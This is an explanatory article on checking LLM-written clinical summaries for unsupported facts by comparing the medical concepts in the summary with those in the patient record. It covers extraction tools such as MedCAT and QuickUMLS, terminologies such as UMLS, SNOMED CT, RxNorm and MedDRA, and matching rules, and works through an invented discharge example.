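# Detecting unsupported facts in generated clinical summaries by medical-concept overlap

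## What counts as an unsupported fact in a clinical summary

Medical-concept overlap is an automatic check on clinical summaries that language models write. Software lists the diseases, symptoms, drugs, tests and procedures mentioned in a summary, looks for each one in the patient's record, and flags those it cannot find. The check takes few resources to run and is easy to explain, but it depends on a particular view of what makes a summary wrong, which not all researchers share.

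A generated clinical summary is a short account of a patient's care that a large language model (LLM) writes from longer documents. The most familiar kind is the discharge summary, which a clinician traditionally writes when a patient leaves hospital. It draws on admission notes, nursing notes, radiology reports and physicians' notes, which together form the source record. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of these documents, according to Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021) in *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*. Other systems turn a recorded consultation into a note, or condense a patient's recent notes for the next doctor. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) examined that last task, with a median of 2,971 words of notes per patient and summaries of about 330 words. Hospitals already use such tools. At one European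 university hospital, 1,028 people used an assistant inside the record system over five months, and summarisation was among the most common tasks in its pilot (Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*).

Someone reading a summary has usually not read the whole record, so they may not question a disease that the patient never had. Kim, Jeong and colleagues, in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, point out that false medical statements from LLMs are hard to spot without expertise because they tend to use the right vocabulary and follow a coherent logic. In an example from *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), a model summarised a consultation about a skin condition and added polycystic ovary syndrome as an explanation, although neither doctor nor patient had mentioned it. A clinician who believed the summary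 might order hormone tests. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) warns that an invented allergy or coexisting disease can spread through the medical record and lead to dangerous decisions. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwan whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had documented. The developers stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.

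Reported rates of unsupported facts depend partly on whether a study counts sentences or whole summaries. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that an LLM had written from primary-care consultations. They found unsupported content in 191 sentences (1.47%), or about two sentences for every five notes, and judged that 84 of these could change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected them. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of the summaries that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote for 100 emergency visits. The two results are therefore closer than a comparison of 1.47% with 42% would suggest. Kornblith also reports a low average potential for harm, 0.57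 on a scale that runs to 7, with only three errors at the level of possible permanent harm or above. The main reason to check summaries is therefore to catch the minority of errors that are serious.

### Faithful and factual

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread probably arises because studies define "hallucination" differently. Asgari and colleagues define it as information that the input does not contain. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible but incorrect information. A true statement with no basis in the record is therefore a hallucination only under the first definition.

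Shing and colleagues call a summary faithful if it contains no information from outside the source, and factual if everything in it is correct, wherever the information came from. In their data, one patient's discharge summary, written by a clinician, listed stable angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) in the medical history, but the earlier notes never mentioned angina. A model that wrote "angina" from those notes would have been correct about the patient but unfaithful to the source. A summary can also be faithful but wrong, as when a model repeats a clinician's mistake from the notes. Under the scoring rules of the PDSQI-9, the instrument that the 2025 validation study tested, this is neither a fabrication nor a falsification.

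The angina case also shows why a clinician-written summary of the same stay, known as a reference summary, cannot replace the source record. The clinician may have spoken to the patient or seen documents that the model never received. Training on such summaries may also teach a model to add unsupported facts. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on clinician-written texts, and the hallucinations that clinicians counted in its output rose from 29 to 57.

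Researchers disagree about whether faithfulness to the source or factual correctness matters more. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and argued that a summariser may draw on background knowledge if the result is better and factually correct. In one of their examples, a model supplied the year of a London mayoral election, 2016, which the article had left out. Shing and colleagues hold that faithfulness is far more important in clinical work, because new information that the source doesn't support makes the model less transparent, even when the information is true.

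The clinical setting favours the stricter view. A model can infer from general medical knowledge what is common among 72-year-olds with diabetes, but not whether a particular patient has had a stroke. A clinician has to confirm that from the record or the patient, whereas anyone can look up a fact like the year of an election. The permissive policy also worked poorly for news summaries, where Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the added information not derived from the article was erroneous. A program that compares a summary only with the record can measure only its faithfulness to the record, not whether it is true of the patient.

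### Additions, contradictions and omissions

A summary can differ from the patient's record by adding something the record does not contain, contradicting the record, or leaving something out.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first two in one summary. Its system breaks a summary into single statements and uses an LLM to judge each against passages retrieved from the record. In an LLM-written summary about a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection, the system found support for 27 of 30 statements. The summary contained an addition, a history of cardiomyopathy (a disease of the heart muscle), which the retrieved passages did not mention. It also contained a contradiction, stating that doctors had put him on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock when, according to the nursing notes, they had done so for a procedure. Contradictions can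 be very small. In the random example that Shing and colleagues print, one model reproduced a patient's history almost perfectly but changed the baseline creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, from 1.3 to 1.5.

Published labels do not exactly match this division. The PDSQI-9 separates fabrication (made-up content) from falsification (distorted content). *CARE* (2026) groups invented diagnoses, wrong negations and wrong timing under "unsupported". Chung and colleagues' system has separate labels for statements the record does not support and statements the record does not address, but it gave the first label to the cardiomyopathy and the second to an equally undocumented episode of vomiting. A hallucination rate from one study may therefore include errors that another study leaves out.

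Omissions are at least as serious a problem. Asgari and colleagues found that the notes left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, and their reviewers rated 286 of these as major, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. But deciding what a summary should have included requires judgement about its reader. In an example from the PDSQI-9 guidance, the summary must mention a bone-density scan if a specialist asks the family doctor to arrange it, but the detail is merely useful if the specialist has already ordered the scan.

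Concept overlap is meant to detect additions, so it checks whether each medical concept in the summary also occurs in the record. Checking the record's concepts against the summary would flag most of the record, since a summary is supposed to leave most of it out. The method is also poorly suited to detecting contradictions, because a statement that contradicts the record often names the same disease or drug.

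The error counts from Seethakantha and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this aim covers. Of the 29 hallucinations in the Llama model's output before fine-tuning, 11 were unsupported conditions, procedures or medications, which are the natural targets of a concept check. Another 8 contradicted the source, and the remaining 10 were unsupported times, locations, names and words. These counts are small and come from one model writing discharge instructions, so the proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

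### The check in outline

A program that compares texts word by word will find no match between "HTN" and "high blood pressure", although both are mentions (stretches of text that name a medical concept) of the same concept. A controlled terminology lets a program match them. It is a maintained list of medical concepts that gives each concept a code and links the concept's accepted names, including synonyms and often abbreviations, to that code. Many terminologies also arrange their concepts in a hierarchy from broad to narrow, which lets a program recognise that two different codes stand for related conditions. In MedDRA, a dictionary that drug regulators use, hepatitis B sits under hepatic viral infections, which sit under hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders, according to *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms*. Other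 widely used resources are SNOMED CT, which covers clinical care broadly, and the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links the names in many separate vocabularies.

With a terminology in place, the check has four steps:

1. **Extract.** Software finds the mentions of medical concepts in the summary and in the source record.
2. **Match.** It assigns codes to the mentions and looks for each summary concept among the concepts of the record.
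3. **Count.** It works out what share of the summary's concepts have no match, a figure known here as the unsupported-concept rate.
4. **Compare.** If the rate exceeds a chosen cut-off, the program flags the sentence or summary for a person to review.

Shing and colleagues used this approach to compare summarisation models, using a program called SciSpacy to find text that might match UMLS entries. They described it as a starting point for approximating how much information two texts share. Seethakantha and colleagues used a similar tool, MedCAT, to flag unsupported content in a draft, and the language model then revised the draft.

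### A worked example

The following case is invented. The source record reads:

> 72F with T2DM, HTN. Admitted with SOB and leg swelling. Denies chest pain. No history of stroke. Echo: EF 35%. Started furosemide 40 mg daily.

The patient is a 72-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes mellitus and hypertension (high blood pressure). The hospital admitted her with shortness of breath and swollen legs. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, showed an ejection fraction of 35%, meaning that each beat pumped out 35% of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber. A normal ejection fraction is above 50%. Furosemide is a diuretic, a drug that helps the body shed excess fluid.

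A language model produces this summary:

> 72-year-old woman with diabetes and hypertension, admitted with heart failure. She had chest pain and a prior stroke. Treated with furosemide 80 mg and warfarin.

The summary reads smoothly and would not look odd in a real chart. It contains four false facts and one inference.

| Summary | Source record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | "Denies chest pain" | False: contradicts the record |
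| Prior stroke | "No history of stroke" | False: contradicts the record |
| Furosemide 80 mg | "furosemide 40 mg daily" | False: contradicts the record |
| Warfarin | No mention | False: added |
| Heart failure | Shortness of breath, leg swelling, ejection fraction of 35%, furosemide | Inference |

The warfarin is unsupported because the record doesn't mention it, but she could still have taken it. This case is invented, so we can specify that she never did. Warfarin prevents blood clots and raises the risk of bleeding, so a doctor who believed the summary might order clotting tests or postpone a procedure. The doubled dose of furosemide could carry over into her next prescription.

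Heart failure is harder to classify. The record never names it, but breathlessness, swollen legs, a weak heartbeat on the scan and later treatment with a diuretic strongly suggest it. *AgenticSum* (2026) would count the diagnosis as hallucinated, because its annotation rules require explicit support in the source and forbid relying on clinical knowledge or plausible inference. Vachhani and colleagues would count it as supported, because they accept a reasonable diagnosis from recorded symptoms and call a claim hallucinated only if it has no basis in the source or contradicts it.

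The choice of rule has a large effect on the measured hallucination rate. Vachhani and colleagues had an LLM judge the notes from 100 consultations under both kinds of rule. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% under the strict version and 9.1% under the inference-aware version, while human annotators found 10.4%. Accepting inferences explains only part of the drop, because the inference-aware version could also consult medical terminologies and look for evidence in every section of the note. Still, the human annotators' rate suggests that people reviewing such notes accept much that a literal reading rejects. By their standard, flagging "heart failure" in this summary would be a false alarm.

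## Turning clinical text into medical concepts

Before a program can compare a summary with a record, it has to turn both texts into lists of medical concepts. Most extraction tools split the text into sentences and words, standardize the words, find words or phrases that may name a concept, look these up in a terminology, and choose a code if there are several candidates, in roughly that order. Clinical notes make every step difficult because clinicians write them quickly, with many abbreviations and few complete sentences.

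### Standardising the words

Sentence splitting comes first because later stages use the rest of the sentence as context. A full stop usually marks the end of a sentence, but not in "Dr. Lee" or "2.5 mg", and many notes contain lists with no full stops. If the splitter joins two list items, the program may find a phrase that nobody wrote. Tokenising then cuts each sentence into tokens, which are mostly words, numbers and punctuation marks. In the invented record of the 72-year-old woman, the tokeniser should split "72F" into "72" and "F" (female).

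Lower-casing makes "Furosemide" at the start of a sentence identical to "furosemide" in the middle of one. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) lower-cased a dictionary of 71,386 pairs of lay and clinical terms and searched notes regardless of case. It matched only whole words and phrases, since matching parts of words would find "flu" in "fluid". Lower-casing does lose some information, because it turns "ALL", an abbreviation for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, into the ordinary word "all".

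Lemmatisation reduces each word to its dictionary form, using a vocabulary and the word's grammatical role. Stemming is cruder. It cuts off endings by fixed rules, and the result may not be a word. The widely used Porter stemmer turns "metastases" into "metastas" and "metastasis" into "metastasi", so the plural and the singular still don't match. A lemmatiser with a suitable vocabulary turns both into "metastasis". The stemmer also merges words that should stay apart, such as "organic" and "organ". Medicine has many Greek and Latin plurals, so lemmatisation is usually the safer choice. A lemmatiser can use the SPECIALIST Lexicon, which comes with UMLS and records the inflections and spelling variants of over a million biomedical and general English entries, according to Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*.

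Lemmatisers make mistakes when they assign a word the wrong part of speech. "Left" is an adjective in "left leg weakness", but it is also the past tense of "leave", so a lemmatiser that treats it as a verb will produce "leave leg weakness", which no terminology contains. Even correct lemmatisation can give two mentions of the same problem different forms. "Bleeding" is a noun in "no further bleeding" and stays as it is, but it is a verb in "the wound is still bleeding" and becomes "bleed".

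The record, the summary and the terminology entries all need to go through the same procedure. If a lemmatiser mistakes "diabetes" for a plural and shortens it to "diabete", the terms will still match as long as the terminology entry is shortened too. If the entry remains "diabetes", the program will miss every mention of the disease. Even the same software can produce different results for the same word, because a terminology entry has no surrounding sentence from which to infer the word's grammatical role.

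The same applies to the later stages. *Summarization of Biomedical Texts using Keyword Extraction, Pretrained Models and Ontological Evaluation* used one extractor on both generated and reference summaries of research abstracts so that the concept lists would be comparable. The release of the terminology should also be the same. Zeng and colleagues replaced the 2020 release of UMLS with one from 2021 while keeping one tool's mention finder fixed, and the average number of concepts linked in a medical exam question rose from 57.7 to 71.8.

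*Mapping anatomical related entities to human body parts based on wikipedia* (2019) reports that adding a normalisation step improved a program that matched 2,224 anatomical mentions in 50 discharge summaries to body parts. Precision, the share of the program's answers that were correct, rose from 83.9% to 86.9%. Recall, the share of the correct answers that it found, rose from 60.4% to 67.0%. F1, which combines the two, rose from 70.2% to 75.7%. These gains are for normalisation as a whole, so lemmatisation alone may contribute less.

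### What lemmatisation cannot join

Lemmatisation only changes the form of a word, so it can't connect "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". The program relies on the terminology to match synonyms. Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT*, give the example of "heart failure", "myocardial failure", "weak heart" and "cardiac failure", which can all map to one code if the terminology lists them. A phrase that isn't listed will not match, even if its meaning is obvious to a clinician.

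Abbreviations are harder because many are ambiguous. "Hr" may mean "heart rate" or "hour". One solution is to expand abbreviations before looking up terms. Tang, Verket and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis*, collected sample passages for the possible meanings of thousands of abbreviations. Their program compares the text around an abbreviation with these samples and chooses the meaning whose samples match best. It was right 96.1% of the time on one test set but only 64.5% on another, which had over 380 different abbreviations in 302 snippets. The researchers had found no sample passages for 59 of those abbreviations.

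When Tang and colleagues expanded abbreviations first, the F1 of their whole pipeline rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on ShARe/CLEF, a collection of hospital documents with hand-labelled concepts. The average gain is modest, but a single abbreviation can matter a great deal to a concept check if it is the record's only mention of a disease.

Misspellings need separate treatment. *MedCAT* (2019) lists poor handling of misspellings among the main limitations of MetaMap, an older tool from the US National Library of Medicine. MedCAT's spell-checker looks for a similar known word, allowing more changed letters in longer words. It never corrects abbreviations, which is sensible because changing one letter of an abbreviation often produces another valid one.

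Word order is the remaining obstacle. Lemmatisation turns "failure of kidneys" into "failure of kidney", which still differs from "kidney failure". If a program also drops small words such as "of" and sorts the rest alphabetically, both phrases become "failure kidney". MedCAT partly handles the problem by ignoring the order of up to two words, not counting small ones. Tang and colleagues still list changes in word order, new synonyms and paraphrases as weaknesses of MedCAT's approach.

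### Finding mentions and choosing codes

Once the words are in standard form, the program looks for candidate spans, the stretches of text that may be mentions. Kraljevic and colleagues describe a simple method that uses an expanding window. In "denies chest pain", the program starts with "denies", finds no concept that begins with that word, and moves on. It marks "chest", a body part, then widens the window to "chest pain", a symptom, and marks that too. It keeps widening the window as long as the text matches a concept or part of a longer name, and otherwise starts again at the next word. The marked concepts can overlap, as these two do.

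Looking up a span often produces several codes, called Concept Unique Identifiers (CUIs) in UMLS. MedCAT chooses between CUIs using the words around the mention. It first learns from names that can mean only one thing, such as "chronic obstructive airway disease", to build a numerical profile of the words that tend to appear near each concept. About 95% of UMLS concepts have at least one such name. For an ambiguous name, MedCAT then compares the surrounding words with the profiles and assigns a code only if the similarity is high enough.

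A language model can also choose the concept. In *AskGLP1* (2026), which analyses patients' online posts about a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, the model receives a mention, the sentence it came from and a numbered list of MedDRA terms. Its instructions are to choose the most specific term that the text fully supports, to answer "none" if nothing fits, and not to turn a symptom into a diagnosis. The last rule is especially relevant to a concept check, because an extractor that coded breathlessness and swollen legs as heart failure would record a diagnosis that no clinician had written.

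### Dictionary matchers and trained models

Extraction tools differ in how they find mentions and in what they output.

| Tool | How it finds mentions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMap | Linguistic rules and a UMLS dictionary | Ranked candidate CUIs |
| QuickUMLS | Approximate matching against a UMLS dictionary | Ranked candidate CUIs |
| SciSpacy | A neural network trained on biomedical text | Spans of text, with ranked CUIs if the user adds its linker |
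| MedCAT | A dictionary, plus learned context for ambiguous names | A code from the chosen terminology, with a confidence score |
| Stanza's clinical model | A neural network trained on clinical notes | Spans labelled as problems, tests or treatments, without codes |

Dictionary matchers need no labelled examples and can only return codes that exist. Trained recognisers can find names that no dictionary lists, but a concept check also needs another program to link those names to codes. For example, Stanza's clinical model can mark both "HTN" and "hypertension" as problems, but it doesn't link them to the same concept.

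MetaMap and SciSpacy were built mainly for scientific literature, while cTAKES, another dictionary-based tool, was built for clinical notes (*Improving Broad-Coverage Medical Entity Linking with Semantic Type Prediction and Large-Scale Datasets*, 2020).

Two tools can assign different CUIs to the same clinical phrase, as QuickUMLS and MedCAT do in an example from *CUICurate* (Blake, Novak and colleagues, 2026). The tools also make different kinds of error. In a test on medical jargon in *MedJEx* (2022), QuickUMLS had a recall of 61% and a precision of 21%, while MedCAT had a recall of 32% and a precision of 46%.

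Even a tool that finds most of the right concepts may add many wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues manually checked the links that two tools, MetaMap and SciSpacy, made between medical concepts and 40 answer options from medical exams. MetaMap found at least one correct concept for every option, but only 64 of its 180 links (36%) were correct. SciSpacy found a correct concept for 36 options, and 57 of its 122 links (47%) were correct. Many of the remaining links were wrong, and others were too general to be informative. Short exam answers offer little context, so both tools may do better on full notes.

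### Accuracy on clinical notes

The table gives F1 scores for finding a concept and assigning the right code, with the newest tests first. MIMIC-IV here means 272 discharge notes from a Boston hospital, labelled by clinical annotators with SNOMED CT codes.

| Test | Extractor | ShARe/CLEF | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamarche and Zouag, October 2026 | UMCR (language model with look-up tools) | 0.56 | 0.35 |
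| | KIRI (dictionary expanded with labelled notes) | – | 0.55 |
| | QuickUMLS | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| | AutoPCR (Stanza finds mentions, a language model chooses codes) | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Tang and colleagues, April 2026 | Their pipeline, with abbreviations expanded | 0.79 | – |
| Kraljevic and colleagues, 2020 | MedCAT | 0.74 | – |
| | MetaMap | 0.63 | – |
| | cTAKES | 0.60 | – |
| | SciSpacy | 0.56 | – |

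Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. Lamarche and Zouag (2026), in *UMCR*, count a mention as correct if it overlaps the labelled text, whereas Kraljevic and colleagues require an exact match, and the two studies use different parts of ShARe/CLEF. Kraljevic and colleagues and Tang and colleagues were also testing their own systems. The rankings within each study are still informative. On MIMIC-IV, the general-purpose dictionary matcher QuickUMLS did badly, while KIRI, a dictionary method that also draws on labelled notes of the same kind, did far better than any other method.

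KIRI won the competition for which the MIMIC-IV labels were made. In *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*, Davidson, Hardman and colleagues (2025) scored entries from 0 to 1 by how closely the characters they assigned to each concept overlapped with the annotators' choices. KIRI scored 0.420 and the best neural system 0.419, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement between the human annotators was about 0.85, which the organisers treat as the highest score a program could reach. Rare concepts were the main difficulty. KIRI scored 0.526 on concepts that appeared in its training notes and 0.270 on those that did not.

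Some of these errors would do little damage in a concept check. All three winning systems failed on the code for "symptom not changed", which annotators had often assigned to the word "stable", although the usual code for that word was a near-synonym, "patient's condition stable". An extractor that assigns the usual code in both the record and the summary still produces a match. Inconsistent coding hurts the check, as when a tool assigns one code to a phrase in the record and another to its equivalent in the summary.

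Training on local records can improve accuracy considerably. At King's College Hospital in London, MedCAT's average F1 rose from 0.64 without training to 0.95 after training on the hospital's own documents and clinicians' corrections. The same model scored 0.90 at another London hospital without further training. These results cover only 14 common groups of conditions and symptoms, but a language model can add conditions outside those groups to a summary.

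### Language models as extractors

A language model asked directly for the codes can return ones that don't exist. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, none of which is now the newest in its line. Without access to a terminology, the models returned SNOMED CT codes that did not exist in the current US release 11% to 19% of the time. Short laboratory abbreviations such as "MCH" and "RDW", which describe red blood cells, were among the worst cases. GPT-5.2 sometimes returned codes from a different vocabulary.

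A program can easily filter out codes that do not exist, but this leaves the affected mentions without a code. The models also chose real codes that were wrong. When the researchers supplied the exact position of every mention, the best model, Opus 4.6, assigned the right code only 45% of the time. When it had to find the mentions itself, it missed nearly half of them. Giving the models five candidate codes to choose from almost eliminated invented codes, but recall fell to between 23% and 25%.

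The researchers work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing extractor, and they used its software to relabel part of the test data. This makes their accuracy figures less reliable than their count of invented codes, which anyone can check against the SNOMED release.

*MedicalBench* (2026) tested newer models on the related task of deciding whether a note documents a given concept, including diseases that the note only implies. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had the best F1, 0.62, compared with 0.47 for the much older GPT-4.1. The benchmark is deliberately hard, so the score doesn't mean that these models would miss a plainly written diagnosis.

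Lamarche and Zouag had more success by letting a language model search the terminology. Their system, UMCR, gives the model written guidelines on what to extract and lets it look up synonyms and related concepts before choosing a code. It beat QuickUMLS on both sets of hospital notes without any training on them. But it averaged 5.3 look-ups per mention, and the MIMIC-IV notes contain about 275 labelled mentions each. Exact matches skip the search, but a long record could still require thousands of look-ups, which removes much of the appeal of concept overlap as a check that needs little computation.

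### The worked example

Suppose a dictionary matcher processes the invented record and summary. Its dictionary includes "SOB", "echo" and "EF", but at first it has no entry for "T2DM" or "HTN".

| Text | Concepts extracted |
|---|---|
| Record, without "T2DM" and "HTN" | Shortness of breath, leg swelling, chest pain, stroke, echocardiography, ejection fraction, furosemide |
| Record, with both resolved | Type 2 diabetes mellitus, hypertension, shortness of breath, leg swelling, chest pain, stroke, echocardiography, ejection fraction, furosemide |
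| Summary | Diabetes mellitus, hypertension, heart failure, chest pain, stroke, furosemide, warfarin |

With the first list, four of the summary's seven concepts have no match: diabetes, hypertension, heart failure and warfarin. The patient's record supports the first two, so both are false alarms caused entirely by the extractor. Adding the two abbreviations to the dictionary removes the false alarm for hypertension. Diabetes may still have no match, because UMLS has separate CUIs for diabetes mellitus (C0011849) and type 2 diabetes mellitus (C0011860), and they match only if the program accepts related concepts. Chest pain and stroke match with or without the abbreviations, even though the record lists both as absent, because the matcher ignores negation.

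Extraction errors have opposite effects in the record and the summary. If the extractor misses "HTN" in the record, the program wrongly flags "hypertension" in the summary. If the extractor misses a fabricated "warfarin" in the summary, the program can't flag it, and the summary looks more faithful than it is.

An extractor can also find concepts that aren't in the text. A false concept in the summary may cause a false alarm, while one in the record can hide a fabrication. For example, "MS" can stand for mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or multiple sclerosis. If the extractor reads "MS" as multiple sclerosis in the record of a patient with mitral stenosis, a summary with a fabricated diagnosis of multiple sclerosis will match the record.

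Diagnoses missed in the summary are a harder problem than those missed in the record, because a summary often names a diagnosis only once. MedCAT's recall on ShARe/CLEF was 0.69, so at that rate it would miss about three in ten fabricated diagnoses. It may miss fewer in practice, since language models tend to write out and correctly spell the terms that clinicians abbreviate. A record often repeats a diagnosis, which gives the extractor more chances to find it. If a diagnosis appears three times and errors are independent, MedCAT would miss all three mentions only about 3% of the time. But the errors are often not independent, because a tool that can't resolve "HTN" in one note will fail on it in every other note.

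In *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries*, Mehenni and Zouaq (2024) used MedCAT to score summaries in this way, and they acknowledge that their score ignores the extractor's uncertainty. A high-recall extractor such as QuickUMLS can reduce false alarms, but its low precision would add many concepts to the record's list that the patient never had, and a fabrication that matched one of them could go undetected.

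## Choosing a terminology and deciding when two concepts match

An extractor can only assign codes that its terminology contains, so the choice of terminology limits which unsupported facts the check can find. The matching rule determines how closely a concept in the summary must resemble one in the record to count as supported. A stricter rule misses fewer fabrications but raises more false alarms.

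### UMLS, SNOMED CT and RxNorm

The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) builds UMLS by collecting names from other vocabularies, including SNOMED CT, RxNorm and MedDRA, and giving all names with the same meaning one CUI. UMLS has about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies, according to NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026).

Much of UMLS is irrelevant to a check for fabrications. It has codes for genes, organisms and even ordinary words such as "woman" and "daily". NLM gives every concept at least one semantic type, a broad category such as "Disease or Syndrome", "Sign or Symptom" or "Pharmacologic Substance", so a program can keep only the types it needs. If it keeps too many, words like "woman" will match in almost every record and make the summary look better supported than it is, but a program that keeps only diseases and symptoms can't flag an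 invented drug.

SNOMED CT is one of the largest vocabularies in UMLS, and hospitals also use it directly in their record systems. According to Dublin Core's *SNOMED Clinical Terms*, it has over 350,000 concepts, which cover diagnoses, symptoms, procedures, body parts and drugs. Chang and Sung (2024) explain in *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models* that it consists of concepts, their names, and relations between concepts. The most useful relation for matching is "is a", as in "type 2 diabetes is a diabetes", because it links each concept to broader ones.

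RxNorm, which NLM also maintains, covers only drugs. The *RxNorm Release Notes* (2026) report 14,641 active ingredients, 5,109 brand names and 17,563 "clinical drugs", which combine an ingredient with a strength and a form, such as a 40 mg furosemide tablet. RxNorm links brand names to ingredients, so a program can match "Lasix" in the record with "furosemide" in the summary.

Whether two drugs match also depends on the level at which the program compares them. At the ingredient level, "furosemide 40 mg" in the invented record matches "furosemide 80 mg" in the summary. At the clinical-drug level they could differ, so the check might catch the error. But it might also flag a correct summary that gives a total dose of 80 mg for a patient who takes two 40 mg tablets.

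### MedDRA

Drug companies and regulators use MedDRA to code suspected adverse reactions so that they can exchange reports, as the Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) explains. MedDRA has five levels. The table shows where type 2 diabetes falls at each level and which other terms a program would treat as the same concept if it compared texts at that level.

| Level | Entry for type 2 diabetes | Also under this entry |
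|---|---|---|
| Lowest Level Term | Type II diabetes mellitus | Nothing |
| Preferred Term | Type 2 diabetes mellitus | Other names for type 2 diabetes |
| High Level Term | Diabetes mellitus (incl subtypes) | Type 1 diabetes |
| High Level Group Term | Glucose metabolism disorders (incl diabetes mellitus) | Low blood sugar |
| System Organ Class | Metabolism and nutrition disorders | Dehydration |

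MedDRA's Lowest Level Terms capture the wording of the original report, and version 28.1 had 81,143 active ones, according to Douglas (2025) in *Team MonoLink at the ALTA Shared Task 2025*. Each Preferred Term represents a single medical concept, so concepts are most naturally compared at that level.

Comparing texts at the Preferred Term level treats "diabetes mellitus" and "type 2 diabetes mellitus" as different concepts, which causes a false alarm in the worked example. Moving up one level removes the false alarm, but the program would then fail to flag a summary that changed type 2 diabetes to type 1. This would be a serious error, because people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive and many people with type 2 do not.

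MedDRA's purpose also explains why it is "not a drug dictionary" (Sharma, 2021, *Introduction to MedDRA*) and why it excludes numerical test results and descriptions of severity. It can code a raised creatinine, but it can't distinguish a creatinine of 1.3 from one of 1.5, or mild heart failure from severe.

The next table shows the results of applying three terminologies to the invented summary if the extractor finds every mention and the program requires identical codes (Preferred Terms in MedDRA) and ignores negation.

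| Summary concept | MedDRA only | RxNorm only | UMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes mellitus | Flagged | No code | Flagged |
| Hypertension | Match | No code | Match |
| Heart failure | Flagged | No code | Flagged |
| Chest pain (false) | Match | No code | Match |
| Stroke (false) | Match | No code | Match |
| Furosemide (false dose) | No code | Match | Match |
| Warfarin (false) | No code | Flagged | Flagged |

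With MedDRA alone, the check flags two conditions that many clinicians would accept and misses all four false facts. It would also miss three of these with UMLS, but it misses the fourth, an invented mention of warfarin, only because MedDRA has no code for the drug.

A check on discharge summaries needs one terminology for conditions and another for drugs. Chang and Sung describe a collection of discharge summaries whose annotators used SNOMED CT for conditions and RxNorm for drugs. MedDRA makes more sense for a narrower check, such as whether a summary contains an invented side effect. Mollá, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the 2025 ALTA Shared Task*, mention a "MedDRA tagger" from 2022 that extracts MedDRA concepts from patient records.

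### Licences and updates

Licences may rule out some terminologies. Anyone who downloads UMLS needs a licence from NLM, and some of the vocabularies in it have further conditions. For MedDRA, which is one of these, NLM refers users to MedDRA's own maintenance organisation for permission. MedDRA requires a subscription, but an organisation needs only one for all its users, according to LIMSWiki.

SNOMED CT is free to use in countries that belong to SNOMED International, which maintains it, according to the organisation's *Get SNOMED CT*. The organisation has 54 members, including the United States and the United Kingdom. NLM notes that SNOMED CT is also free in low-income countries and for qualifying research projects anywhere. Elsewhere the charge depends on the country's income, and SNOMED International lists $1,954 a year for a hospital in a high-income non-member country.

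A free alternative, described in SNOMED International's *Global Patient Set*, contains codes and names but none of the relations between concepts. A program using it could check whether two codes were identical, but not whether one concept was broader than the other.

The maintainers also update their terminologies often, UMLS and MedDRA twice a year and SNOMED CT every month. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) reports that 19 concepts were retired from one small branch alone. If a hospital stored coded diagnoses years ago and now codes new summaries with the current release, a retired code in the record won't match its replacement in the summary unless the program translates it first.

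### Matching by words and codes

Once both texts have been turned into lists of concepts, the program needs a rule for comparing them. The rules below are listed roughly from strict to tolerant.

| Rule | Example of a correct match | Example of a wrong match |
|---|---|---|
| Same string | "Stroke" and "stroke" | "MS" (mitral stenosis) and "MS" (multiple sclerosis) |
| Same code | "HTN" and "high blood pressure" | The same two meanings of "MS", if the extractor gives both one code |
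| Parent or child code | "Diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" | Type 1 and type 2 diabetes, if a shared parent is enough |
| Similar string | "Furosemide" and "furosemde" | "Hypertension" and "hypotension" |
| Similar embedding | "Cytoreductive surgery" and "neoplasm debulking" | "Leukocytosis" and "WBC count" |

NLM's *Statistics* (2025) show that a program can match only a small share of names by standardising their wording. The 2025 release of UMLS had 14.16 million distinct names for 3.45 million concepts. Ignoring differences such as capital letters, word endings and word order reduced the number of names by less than 10%, to 12.95 million. Translations account for part of the remaining gap, since about 39% of the names in UMLS aren't English, but many of the rest are synonyms and abbreviations.

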